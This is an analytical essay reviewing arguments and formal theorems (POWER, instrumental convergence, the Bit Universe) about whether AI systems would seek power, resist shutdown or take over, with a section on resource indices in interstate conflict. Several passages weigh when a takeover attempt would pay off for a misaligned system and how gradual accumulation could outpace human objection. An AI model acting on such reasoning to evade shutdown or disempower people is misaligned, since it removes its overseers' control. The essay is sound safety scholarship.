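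The three notions do not always coincide. The presidency brings enormous control over resources, but it is only moderately useful across the range of people's goals. It would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Levinstein and Rushing also describe a great mathematician who wants to spend her life proving theorems. She needs to stay alive and have some money for food and shelter. She would cross the street for ten million dollars, but she might well refuse to spend years getting rich, because that would take her away from mathematics.

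Levinstein and Rushing think an AI system with goals would predictably seek goal robust power, but they find it much less clear that it would seek control over resources. They imagine an agent that wants a hundred thousand followers on Twitter. It could become famous for something else, pay people to follow it, get very good at writing scathing posts, or take over the world and force people to follow it. The best option depends on the agent's talents and on what it starts with. An AI system with no body and no money might find it easier to trade with humans than to overpower them. But it might attack if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or if it needed a great deal of some material that people also need.

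They support this with an account of what seeking goal-robust power involves. A system has to distinguish how the world is from how it wants the world to be, and judge where its plans might fail. It has to work backwards from its goal to the conditions the goal requires, then break those conditions down further. A system that plans like this will value only what its goal requires, which may have nothing to do with the things that make people powerful.

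The main example is a system whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi. People usually expect it to seize chip factories and turn as much matter as possible into computers. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that it might do better to seed the galaxy with hardy microorganisms engineered to calculate pi, which could be less vulnerable to hostile superintelligences, alien civilisations and cosmic accidents. Or it might let others keep the factories and try to ensure that there is always an economy able to produce and improve chips.

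These plans are less reassuring than they may seem. Anyone who can seed a galaxy already has a good deal of power. And a system that could keep an economy producing chips indefinitely, even if people lost interest in making them, would have to be able to direct what people do. Under Levinstein and Rushing's definition, that is resource control power, even if the system owns no factories. The example is better evidence that a system could seek control over resources without holding them than that it would not seek control. It makes counting the system's holdings look less useful without making the system look much safer.

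Levinstein and Rushing say in a footnote that someone who could become king of the world but decides not to is still powerful, though less so than an actual king, who can direct resources more easily. The size of this difference must depend on how hard it would be to take the throne. An AI system that could gain control of a large data centre in an afternoon is nearly as powerful today as it would be with the data centre. If it needed ten years and everybody could see what it was doing, the difference would be very large.

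They conclude that, unless we know an AI system's goal and how it could reliably achieve it, we should be agnostic about whether it would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. By this they mean that very high and very low probabilities are both unreasonable. Their own estimate, which they call personal and do not derive, is 25 per cent, so someone who is agnostic in this sense can still be alarmed. This estimate can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5 or 10 per cent, which is the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 that occurs only if all six of his premises are true.

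### Resources as a forecast

Someone worried about AI can accept all of these distinctions and still think resources predict power well. People who don't know a system's goals have to go by what is useful for many goals, and Levinstein and Rushing say goal-agnostic power is relevant for this purpose. Money is useful for many goals because many people will accept it in exchange for many things. A reserve also protects its owner against surprises, like the taxi fare.

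The defence is stronger for the kind of system Carlsmith has in mind. He assumes that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It would therefore already have much of the skill needed to turn resources into power. For example, a system that was better than any human at business strategy would probably be able to make good use of a fortune it had stolen.

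When two chess players are of similar strength, the one who is a rook ahead will nearly always win, so counting pieces predicts the result very well, even though a rook is not itself the ability to win. But a grandmaster can give a beginner a queen at the start and still expect to win, while someone who only counted pieces would back the beginner. Counting works when the players are about equally skilled, and the worry about advanced AI is that its skills would be very different from ours. If a system were much more skilled than its opponents, counting its resources would underestimate its power.

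It is also possible to overestimate a system's power from its resources, because people react to what it acquires. If a company finds ten thousand unauthorised copies of a system on its network, it will try much harder to remove the system than if it finds one. The extra copies are still extra resources, and some may survive. But the forecast that more resources bring more power assumes that nothing else changes, and opponents who notice the resources will try to counter them.

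A substantial part of the defence still holds. More money or computing capacity usually helps a given system against given opponents. But a forecast of catastrophe also depends on whether the system would try to get those resources.

### If takeover is easy

In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that this question is harder than the classic arguments made it look. He compares an AI system's best plan for taking over the world with its best plan that does not involve taking over. The system's choice depends on how content it would be without a takeover, how much it would gain from a successful one, whether it objects to anything it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. He thinks classic analyses such as Bostrom's 2014 book relied heavily on the assumption that some systems could take over very easily, by many different routes and with almost no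 chance of failure. Such a system might try to take over even if it only slightly preferred ruling the world.

Even a small chance of failure can make seizing power a bad choice for an AI system. Suppose that a system's only goal is to make one paperclip, and it is already 99.9 per cent sure that it has done so. Taking over the world to check could raise its confidence by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the attempt carried a 1 per cent chance that people would shut the system down and destroy the paperclip, the expected loss would be about ten times the largest possible gain. A system with a more ambitious goal might still take the risk, but predicting whether it would requires knowing the goal and how much weight the system gives it.

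Assuming that takeover is easy also changes how resources relate to power. A system that could take over the world whenever it liked would already have power, like the person who could become king, and seizing factories and data centres would be more an exercise of that power than a source of it. Resources would add most to the power of a weaker system that had to build up its position gradually, but that system would face the risks that make a takeover attempt less attractive. The classic argument is therefore most convincing about a system's motives when takeover is easy, which is also when resources add least to its power.

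Gradual accumulation could still be dangerous. Carlsmith notes that a takeover could begin with a system that only wants somewhat more freedom or resources. Small gains may also be easy and legal to make. A system that earned money by selling its services would not need to risk open conflict, and could be in a much stronger position by the time anyone objected. Anyone arguing that this leads to human disempowerment would have to explain why people would keep allowing it, or why they would be unable to stop it by the time they tried.

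### How much power a system would pursue

Thorstad thinks the usual defences of instrumental convergence do not establish enough to support the argument for catastrophe. Even if power would help with many goals, and many agents would pursue some of it, the argument needs a stronger thesis, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He says that he very much hopes for his salary every month, but that hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, partly because most people do not find the prospect appealing.

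A common reply is that AI systems may not share our scruples, because developers will deploy systems with the wrong goals. Thorstad answers that whether this supports the argument depends on how wrong the goals are. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not worrying. The argument requires a system that cares far too little about disempowering people, or values something else so much that it would disempower them to get it.

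The usual examples of AI systems with faulty goals do not go nearly that far. In one, an agent was trained to minimise the number of tomatoes it could see that needed watering, and it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks systems with a better grasp of human values are less likely to make such mistakes. He prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no.

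This is weak evidence. A system may know the right answer to a question about ethics and still act badly in the middle of a long task, and a system that intended to deceive people would give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wished to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. His criticism of the examples is stronger. Very simple agents that misunderstand a game do not show whether a much more capable system would sacrifice humanity for its goal.

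Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may also be a stronger thesis than the argument for catastrophe needs. Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. A single system might be enough if it could take over alone, even if most others would be content with a modest budget. But a defender who relies on this weaker premise can no longer infer the danger from what would be useful for most goals. They have to make claims about the systems companies will actually build, including how companies train them and what the systems come to want.

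## What the mathematical models count as power

Several researchers have tried to prove that most goals give a capable agent reason to gather resources or power. Some build resources into their models by letting an agent's holdings determine what it can do. They can show that an agent would take resources, but only by assuming that resources are useful. Others measure how well an agent could pursue its goals from a given position. They can show that an agent would keep its options open, but this doesn't establish whether money or computing resources would help it do so.

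### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe with a finite number of regions, each in some state at each moment. At each step, a single agent divides its resources among the regions, or keeps some back, and chooses one action for each region. The resources it has put into a region determine which actions are available there. The action changes the region's state, and it may use up resources, return them or yield new ones. The agent's goal depends only on the final state of each region, and it follows the plan with the highest total value.

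Almost anything can be a resource in this model, including technology. For instance, a furnace would be a resource that the agent needs to turn ore into iron.

The theorems are about what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan for one region that gives back everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. They have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later repay it. (Their formal definition is stricter, because every single step has to return what went into it.)

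Suppose the agent does not care what happens in some region. The first theorem shows that at least one best plan draws new resources from the region if a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some best plan leaves free. This is a weak result, since another plan that leaves the region alone may be just as good. The second theorem shows that every best plan draws on the region if the extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. The third covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Such an agent will still take resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference the region's state could make to the agent. For example, if ruining a forest would lose the agent at most 5 units of value, and the wood would bring it 8 units elsewhere, it will take some wood.

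The three theorems don't settle how much the agent will take. Benson-Tilsen and Soares address that question with a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and 1s count for more in some regions than in others. If it does not care about a region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to use the energy on, it will burn every bit in that region or all but one. If it does care, it will leave at most one 0 there and turn the other bits into 1s or burn them. The region changes in either case, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that any people living there would be unlikely to get what they want.

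They use the model to answer critics who expect AI systems to trade with people, or to leave Earth alone because there is so much energy elsewhere. The agent would trade only if trading brought in more resources than taking. It would also take Earth's energy even if it had other sources, unless doing so used up more resources than it gained. They cite an estimate that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The reasoning is sound, but the resources needed to take over Earth's supply depend largely on how well people could resist, which is an input to the model.

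Resources are useful in this model because Benson-Tilsen and Soares define them so that they "can only lead to more freedom of action". The agent can always leave resources unused, loses nothing by holding them, and always knows the best use for them. The model can represent a useless resource, such as a million dollars in a frozen account, which would unlock no actions, but not a useful resource that the agent doesn't know how to use. One region can affect another only through the agent's resources, so a theft in one region never puts people in another on their guard.

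*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, describes drives such as resource acquisition as tending to increase an agent's "general influence and freedom of action". The model represents freedom of action, but influence over people is harder to find in it because people appear only as part of a region's state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, and that the model can include other agents only by assuming that their agent can predict how the others will respond.

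Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the first two theorems unsurprising. An agent that cares nothing for people will not treat them well, just as Thorstad grinds coffee beans without worrying about their welfare. The third theorem is more interesting because it covers agents that do care about people, but the outcome depends on how much they care. In the Bit Universe, the designers could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then bring resources into it from elsewhere. Thorstad calls this fault designer neutrality because the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the system, even though we want to know what they will build.

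This objection only partly succeeds. A large weight would stop the agent from burning the human region to improve others, but the agent would still fill the region with 1s, which is good for the inhabitants only if they like 1s. Designers would have to get right both what the agent values about the region and how much weight it gives the region. The theorems do not show that this is very hard, though it may be.

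### How POWER measures a position

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines power without referring to resources. It uses a Markov decision process with a finite set of states, in which an agent chooses an action at each step. The current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R represents a goal by giving each state s a numerical reward, R(s). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. If g is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

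V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent would collect from state s onwards if it followed the best possible policy for R. Turner and colleagues then define

POWER(s) = ((1 − g) / g) × the average, over reward functions R, of (V*(s) − R(s)).

The average weights each reward function by its probability. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward, which leaves the rewards from the next step on. A reward of 1 at every later step would add up to g/(1 − g), and multiplying by (1 − g)/g turns this back into 1. POWER is therefore a kind of average reward per step, in the same range as the rewards.

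Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A system that has shut down for good gets the same reward at every step, whatever its goal, and its POWER is 1/2. If a system can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it can choose the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. If it can visit the other state but has to come straight back each time, its POWER is about 7/12 when g is close to 1. So POWER depends on what the system can do with the states it reaches, not just on how many there are.

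The paper introduces power with the saying "money is power", but money does not appear in its definition. More money raises an agent's POWER only if it lets the agent reach states that would be better for some of its possible goals. The transition probabilities already reflect whether the bank will honour a payment and whether a guard will open the door, so POWER accounts for the surroundings that relational measures of resources try to capture. But calculating POWER requires a complete description of the agent's environment.

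POWER also depends on which goals one thinks likely, as Levinstein and Rushing's goal agnostic power does. If we were certain that an agent wanted only to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER.

### Coins and things to buy

Suppose an agent has to buy one thing and keep it forever, and the agent's reward at every later step is the value of that thing. Coins have no value in themselves. Each thing's value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others, so the highest of n values averages n/(n + 1).

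| Coins | Things the agent can afford | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 7 | 7/8 |

The agent with 100 coins finds only one thing for sale, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent with 10 coins and three affordable things has a POWER of 3/4. Ranking these two agents by coins would therefore reverse their order by POWER. The last two agents have equal holdings and differ only in that prices are lower where the second one shops.

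Going from one option to three adds 1/4 to the agent's POWER, going from three to seven adds 1/8, and going from seven to fifteen would add 1/16. POWER never reaches 1, however many options the agent gains. An agent that can already expect 7/8 would therefore turn down a gamble for the best possible outcome if the chance of getting nothing were more than one in eight.

The gains shrink this fast only because good things are common in the example. If each thing instead had one chance in a thousand of being worth 1 and were otherwise worthless, having three options would be worth about 0.003 on average and having seven about 0.007. The extra four would more than double the agent's POWER, and it would have reason to keep adding options for a long time. The mathematics does not settle whether goals are more like the first case or the second.

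POWER is also insensitive to holdings that an agent could easily replace. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of those states differs by at most (1 − g) times the range of possible rewards, which is 0.01 when rewards run from 0 to 1 and g is 0.99. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows more generally that if every state can be reached from every other, POWER is the same everywhere when g is 1. A patient system that could rent a thousand servers at will, and return them just as easily, has nearly the same POWER with or without them. Resources make a large difference to a patient agent's POWER only when the agent could not easily get them later, or could not recover from being without them.

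### What the theorem proves

POWER depends on which goals are assumed to be likely, so Turner and colleagues wanted a result that does not depend on that choice. They take a reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. They say one action beats another for "most" reward functions if, for any starting reward function, at least as many shufflings favour the first action as favour the second.

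Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the part of the environment on the right contains a copy of everything it could do on the left, and perhaps more. If there is no other way into either part, going right is optimal for most reward functions. The proof works by swapping the rewards of the states on the left with the rewards of their copies on the right. This turns every reward function that makes going left strictly better into one that makes going right strictly better, so reward functions that favor left can't outnumber those that favor right. Under similar conditions, going right also leads to more POWER for most distributions over goals.

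Another theorem shows that agents that care only about their average reward in the long run tend to end up in whichever part of the environment allows more long-run patterns of behavior. Shutdown allows only one, so they tend to avoid it. For example, under most reward functions in the video game Pac-Man, it is best not to run into a ghost immediately, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

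"Most" could still mean barely more than half. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the figure in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They show that in a small environment with four states where the agent can stay, including shutdown, avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the ways to shuffle the rewards among those states, because the highest reward lands on shutdown a quarter of the time. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

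These theorems answer the complaint that expecting AI systems to seek power is just anthropomorphism. They do not show that an agent would gather resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture, extrapolating from their results, that when g is close to 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents. But accumulating a resource can also close off options. A system that spent all its money on servers it could not resell would have more computing capacity but fewer things it could do next.

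The theorems show that agents tend to keep their options open, but the argument for catastrophe works only if they pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this kind of gap premise shifting. Resisting shutdown does not itself make a system dangerous, though it would make a dangerous system harder to stop.

The definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek it. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going north leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with 2/3. With randomly chosen rewards, going north is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals. Similarly, someone who wants to visit one of two shops down the road has no reason to go to the railway station first, even though trains run from there to both shops and to a third.

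### Counting states

Thorstad also criticizes the way the theorem counts. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that going to Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

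Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad answers. They could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them about equally. But then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and it matters little that shutdown is a single state. Or they could say that the agent would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make dangerous systems harmless.

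The first answer is surely better. A defender could add that companies train systems to do things in the outside world, such as fixing code or selling shoes, so the systems' goals depend on differences between outside states and not on differences between ways of counting sheep. That would restore the reason to avoid shutdown, but only by relying on what we know about the goals of real systems, which the theorem was meant to do without.

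Knowing an agent's goals can also remove the reason to expect harm. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her, so most ways of shuffling a decent person's values among the possible outcomes would favour harming her. Thorstad points out that this gives us no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. Turner and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that some shufflings may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive to seek power in harmful ways.

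The theorem is also about optimal policies, which training rarely produces. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats power-seeking as proved or measured wherever that is now possible, notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not generally optimise reward. Thorstad raises a related worry that he calls the wise fool problem. The theorems model agents with simple tools from reinforcement learning, in which rewards attach directly to states, but the argument for catastrophe concerns systems clever enough to defeat humanity. Such systems might weigh reasons for and against shutdown in ways that the model cannot represent.

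### The assumption of perfect play

V* is what an agent would get from the best possible policy, whether or not the agent could find that policy. POWER therefore depends on an agent's position but not on its skill. A beginner and a world champion have the same POWER in the same chess position. In Morriss's terms, POWER is the ableness a perfect agent would have in the actual agent's place.

Turner and colleagues point out that this can give strange results. For any lottery, some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win. In another appendix, they define a version of POWER for imperfect agents, which replaces the best possible policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows about.

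In one example, an agent faces an enormous number of possible actions at every step. Half of its first actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right there are three final states, but only one action leads to each of the first two, and all the others lead to the third. If the values of the final states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ordinary POWER of the position on the right is 3/4 and that of the position on the left is 2/3. But an agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions on the right. In practice it has one option there, worth 1/2 on average, and two on the left, worth 2/3, so it is better off going left.

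The agent's score at the starting point rises as it learns, from 1/2 if it acts at random to 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the five final states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Its surroundings haven't changed and it has acquired only knowledge, so the increase is a numerical example of conversion.

So although POWER avoids confusing power with resources, its standard version leaves out skill, just as a count of resources does. It could greatly overestimate the power of a weak system in a rich environment. The version for imperfect agents fixes this, but calculating it for a real AI system would require knowing what the system would do in pursuit of every goal it might have, which is much harder to find out than how much money it has.

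### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were random. Gallow represents desires as numbers assigned to complete ways the world could go. The argument assumes that these numbers all have the same expected value, that each is as likely to be above that value as below it, and that learning some of them would tell us nothing about the others. It follows that, for any two courses of action, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. We should therefore not think the agent more likely than not to acquire resources or protect its own survival.

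He does find that an agent with random desires is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that give it more choices later. In one of his examples, an agent is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and waiting has no drawback or risk, the agent will take the first only if it likes that one best, which has a probability of one in ten.

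Gallow denies that wanting more choices amounts to wanting to survive or have more resources. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it lives, it faces the same choice again. An agent that settles on a complete plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because far more plans begin with playing. The case is artificial, since an agent that stays alive would normally have further choices to make, but it shows that a bias towards having more choices can favour risking one's life.

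A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that none of his models include the kind of action in dispute, one that is supposed to put an agent in a better position for later. Gallow replied that his results hold for every decision, however one describes it. The commenter then raised a stronger objection, that the even odds apply to comparisons between two complete plans, but the question is what most of the best plans have in common.

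The difference is large even in a small case. Suppose an agent can either take one prize at once or first buy a tool that lets it make any one of nine others. If we compare taking the prize with one particular plan that starts with buying the tool, each is equally likely to be better. But the best of all ten plans starts with buying the tool nine times out of ten.

The commenter is right, and the bias towards more choices that Gallow describes leads to the same conclusion. Buying the tool is likely because it makes nine more outcomes available. If it added none, the odds would be even, however much the tool cost. Gallow's result counts against the idea that agents with random desires want resources as such, but not against the idea that they want whatever widens their choices.

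The commenter also proposed a more realistic test. A thousand numbers describe the world, and an agent can nudge them up or down over a million steps. The agent can also choose to first develop technology that makes each nudge ten times larger. Gallow was not sure what an agent with random desires would do there. More plans begin with developing the technology, but those plans may also leave more to chance. Another reader objected to the assumption that whether an agent likes one world is independent of whether it likes others. The assumption looks implausible, since an agent that likes one world will probably also like a world that differs from it by a single grain of sand.

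### Ranking options without knowing the goal

Tarsney thinks of power as the ability to influence how likely various outcomes are. Each choice an agent makes leaves it with a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it could still bring about. A choice that leaves open every lottery another does, and some more, gives more power in a minimal sense, and an agent with random goals is more likely to make it than the other. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will almost certainly choose the larger set, and will accept a small enough risk of something bad to get it.

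Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing could extend an agent's lotteries in every direction, because they can raise its chance of success at any goal. This comes closer than the other results to a proof that resources bring power. But Tarsney adds that supposing a resource helps with every goal involves quite a bit of idealisation. Real choices nearly always rule out some options. An agent that took a job to earn money, for example, would have less time and so would lose some of its earlier lotteries.

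We can compare more choices if we ignore which outcomes an agent controls and look only at how much control it has. Tarsney proves that random agents tend to pursue this kind of control too, provided the difference in control is large enough in a sense he defines. But he proves that no such method can rank every pair of choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it pick one outcome and make it three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the expected value of each choice to two agents, one easy to please and one hard to please.

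| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome is worth 1, nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The first agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. No single ranking of the choices by power would predict what both agents do.

With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, POWER ranks favouring an outcome (about 0.57) slightly above ruling one out (about 0.55). But the ranking comes from this assumption about goals, and a different assumption would reverse it. A single figure for a system's power always depends on a guess about what the system might want.

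The problem matters less if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which for Tarsney is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could do better, whatever its goal, and coming very close is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects most agents to be tempted by it unless they are already doing well without it or the attempt would require them to give up a great deal. He expects instrumental convergence to predict much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power is risky.

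### More than one agent

None of these models shows whether one agent's gain in power is another's loss. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet understand formally whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. They cite earlier work on games with one AI player and one human player. That work measured empowerment, which is roughly the range of results that a player's actions can have. The AI players behaved like adversaries when they minimised the human's empowerment and were helpful when they maximised it. But they were acting on the human's empowerment directly, so the experiments do not show what happens to people when a system pursues only its own.

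Power in Tarsney's sense need not be scarce. He imagines a group of very meek friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and refuse to give way, because each then has the power to get what they want only if the others cannot prevent it.

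*A mathematical theory of power* (2024) measures power over others directly, by how much one player's attitude to another can change what the other gets. In its Lutheran Game, God chooses between two options and Man has no choice to make. Man gets 100 if God is well disposed and loses 100 if God is ill disposed, so God has total potential power over Man, who has none over God. In another game, with a landowner and two peasants, the peasants have power over each other. The landowner has none over them because this simplified game gives the landowner no decision to make, although a measure based on land owned would rank the landowner first.

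The coin example can show how much depends on what the agents want. Suppose a shop has one each of three items, and A buys before B. A gets the item it values most, which is worth 3/4 to it on average. B would also have averaged 3/4 if A had not been there.

| B's tastes | B's average result | B's loss from A's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| The same as A's | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Unrelated to A's | 2/3 | 1/12 |
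| The opposite of A's | 3/4 | 0 |

If A and B have the same tastes, A always takes what B wanted most. If their tastes are opposite, A takes what B wanted least, and B loses nothing. A's purchase, money and POWER are the same in all three cases, so nobody could work out B's loss by looking at A alone.

B's loss can also be much greater than A's gain. If A bought all three things, its result would still be 3/4, since it has a use for only one of them, but B would get nothing. A would have a reason to buy them all if it expected B to use what B bought against it, or if there were even a small chance that A would need a spare. An AI system that took far more computing than its task required could harm people in the same way while adding very little to what it could do.

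## How well resources predict outcomes between states

Conflicts between states can show how useful resources are without relying on the assumptions someone builds into a mathematical model. Governments have counted soldiers and ships for centuries, and historians know how most of their conflicts ended, so one can check whether the side with more usually got what it wanted.

Most scholars who use such counts don't equate them with power. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, the usual measures of economic size and military might are proxies for power that are "correlated with it (at least, most conflict scholars think so)". They leave out morale and diplomatic skill, which are harder to quantify. These scholars make the modest claim that resources are evidence of power, and data can support or undermine it.

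### Six shares of the world total

The standard measure of a state's resources is the Composite Index of National Capability, which the political scientist J. David Singer and colleagues devised in the early 1970s for the Correlates of War project, a collection of data on conflict that goes back to 1816. The index has six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A state's index each year is the average of its shares of the world total in each component. To compare two states, researchers use the capability ratio, which is one state's index divided by the sum of both, so a ratio of 0.5 means the two are equal.

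Here are two invented states.

| Component | A's share of world total | B's share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 6% | 1% |
| Military personnel | 1% | 5% |
| Iron and steel | 2% | 4% |
| Energy | 3% | 3% |
| Total population | 1% | 6% |
| Urban population | 2% | 5% |
| Average | 2.5% | 4% |

A's capability ratio is 2.5/(2.5 + 4), or about 0.38. A spends six times as much as B on its armed forces but still ranks as the weaker state, because all six components have equal weight and B has a large population. The index also counts city dwellers twice. Equal weights don't account for changes in technology either. Steel output was a good sign of military strength when wars depended on battleships and heavy guns, but it is a poorer one now. By this index, the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s, and China overtook the United States in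 the 1990s.

Despite its faults, the ratio compares one side's holdings with the other's, as Dowding recommends. In the two-bidder auction, this comparison was enough to predict the winner every time.

### What happened in actual disputes

In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the capability ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A few of these disputes are wars, but many are much smaller, such as the seizure of a fishing boat, and often neither side gets what it wanted.

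So a measure can be relational and still be nearly useless for predicting outcomes. The capability ratio could perform poorly because its six components contain little information about who will prevail, or because averaging them loses that information. To test this, Carroll and Kenkel used the same underlying data to build the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score. They used machine learning to find the combinations of components that best predicted how disputes ended, rather than deciding beforehand how much each component should count. This method can capture, for example, that soldiers matter more to a state that can afford to equip them, or that steel mattered more in one century than in the next. The DOE score was an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio at predicting outcomes.

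The improvement is large, but the starting point was very low. If the ratio removed 1 per cent of the error from guessing, a measure ten times better would remove 10 per cent and leave 90 per cent. Because both measures used the same data, the improvement does show that much of the ratio's failure came from its formula.

The choice of measure also affects what researchers conclude about war. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study in which William Reed and colleagues examined how the risk of conflict depends on whether a state's power matches its share of the benefits. With DOE scores, the risk was always highest when the state with the smallest share of the benefits had most of the power, which contradicts the original conclusions. They also repeated 18 other analyses of pairs of states that had controlled for power while studying something else. Replacing the standard measure with DOE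 scores usually improved the fit, both on the cases used to estimate the model and on cases held back to test it.

However, resources can be evidence of power without causing it. A large steel industry may be correlated with victory partly because countries that have one also tend to have railways, engineers and competent officials. A machine-learned score will use that correlation whether or not steel helps states win. The finding that well-resourced states tend to win therefore supports the arguments about AI only if those resources are part of why they win.

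### Subtracting the costs

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley argues that the standard measures, gross domestic product and military spending, fail because they count what a country produces or spends without deducting what it needs to feed its people, keep order and guard its borders. Only the remainder is available for use against other states, so these measures overstate the power of poor countries with large populations. Nineteenth-century China had a larger economy than Britain when it lost the Opium Wars, but its farmers ate most of what they grew.

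Beckley makes the same case in the book *Unrivaled*. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of the book, describes his method as a balance sheet of a country's assets and liabilities. Such a balance sheet is hard to fill in for every country over two centuries, so as a shortcut he multiplies GDP by GDP per person. GDP stands for the size of a country's resources, and GDP per person for how efficiently it uses them.

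The shortcut and the balance sheet can produce quite different results. Suppose country P is large and poor, country Q is small and rich, and each person in both needs $1,500 a year to live on.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 billion | 50 million |
| GDP per person | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| GDP | $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| GDP left after living costs | $0.5 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
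| GDP × GDP per person, with P's set at 1 | 1 | 11 |

P is ahead on GDP alone. Q has about three times as much as P left after living costs, but eleven times P's score on the shortcut. The shortcut can be further off with real countries. Qatar has a GDP of about $200 billion and Vietnam one of about $430 billion, but GDP per person is around $80,000 in Qatar and $4,300 in Vietnam. Multiplying the two figures gives Qatar roughly nine times Vietnam's score, though Vietnam would probably win a war between them.

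Beckley tested his index on great powers, where such oddities are rarer. He found that it predicted the outcomes of their wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than gross indicators did. It also improved the fit of most of the recent studies in which he substituted it for the usual measures. His index is cruder than the DOE score, but it is easier to see why it should work. If GDP per person reflects how well a state turns wealth into military strength, it provides a rough measure of that ability before the fighting starts.

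The difference between gross and net resources would also apply to an AI system that paid its own running costs. If a system had a thousand copies on rented servers and each copy spent all its earnings on rent, it would have nothing left for anything else, even though it looks much stronger than a system with ten copies. A missed payment could also shut the copies down.

### Resources for one contest and not another

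David Baldwin's explanation of the failed predictions would apply even if every resource were counted accurately. If deterring a nuclear attack takes different resources from influencing trade policy, as he noted, no single total can measure a state's power.

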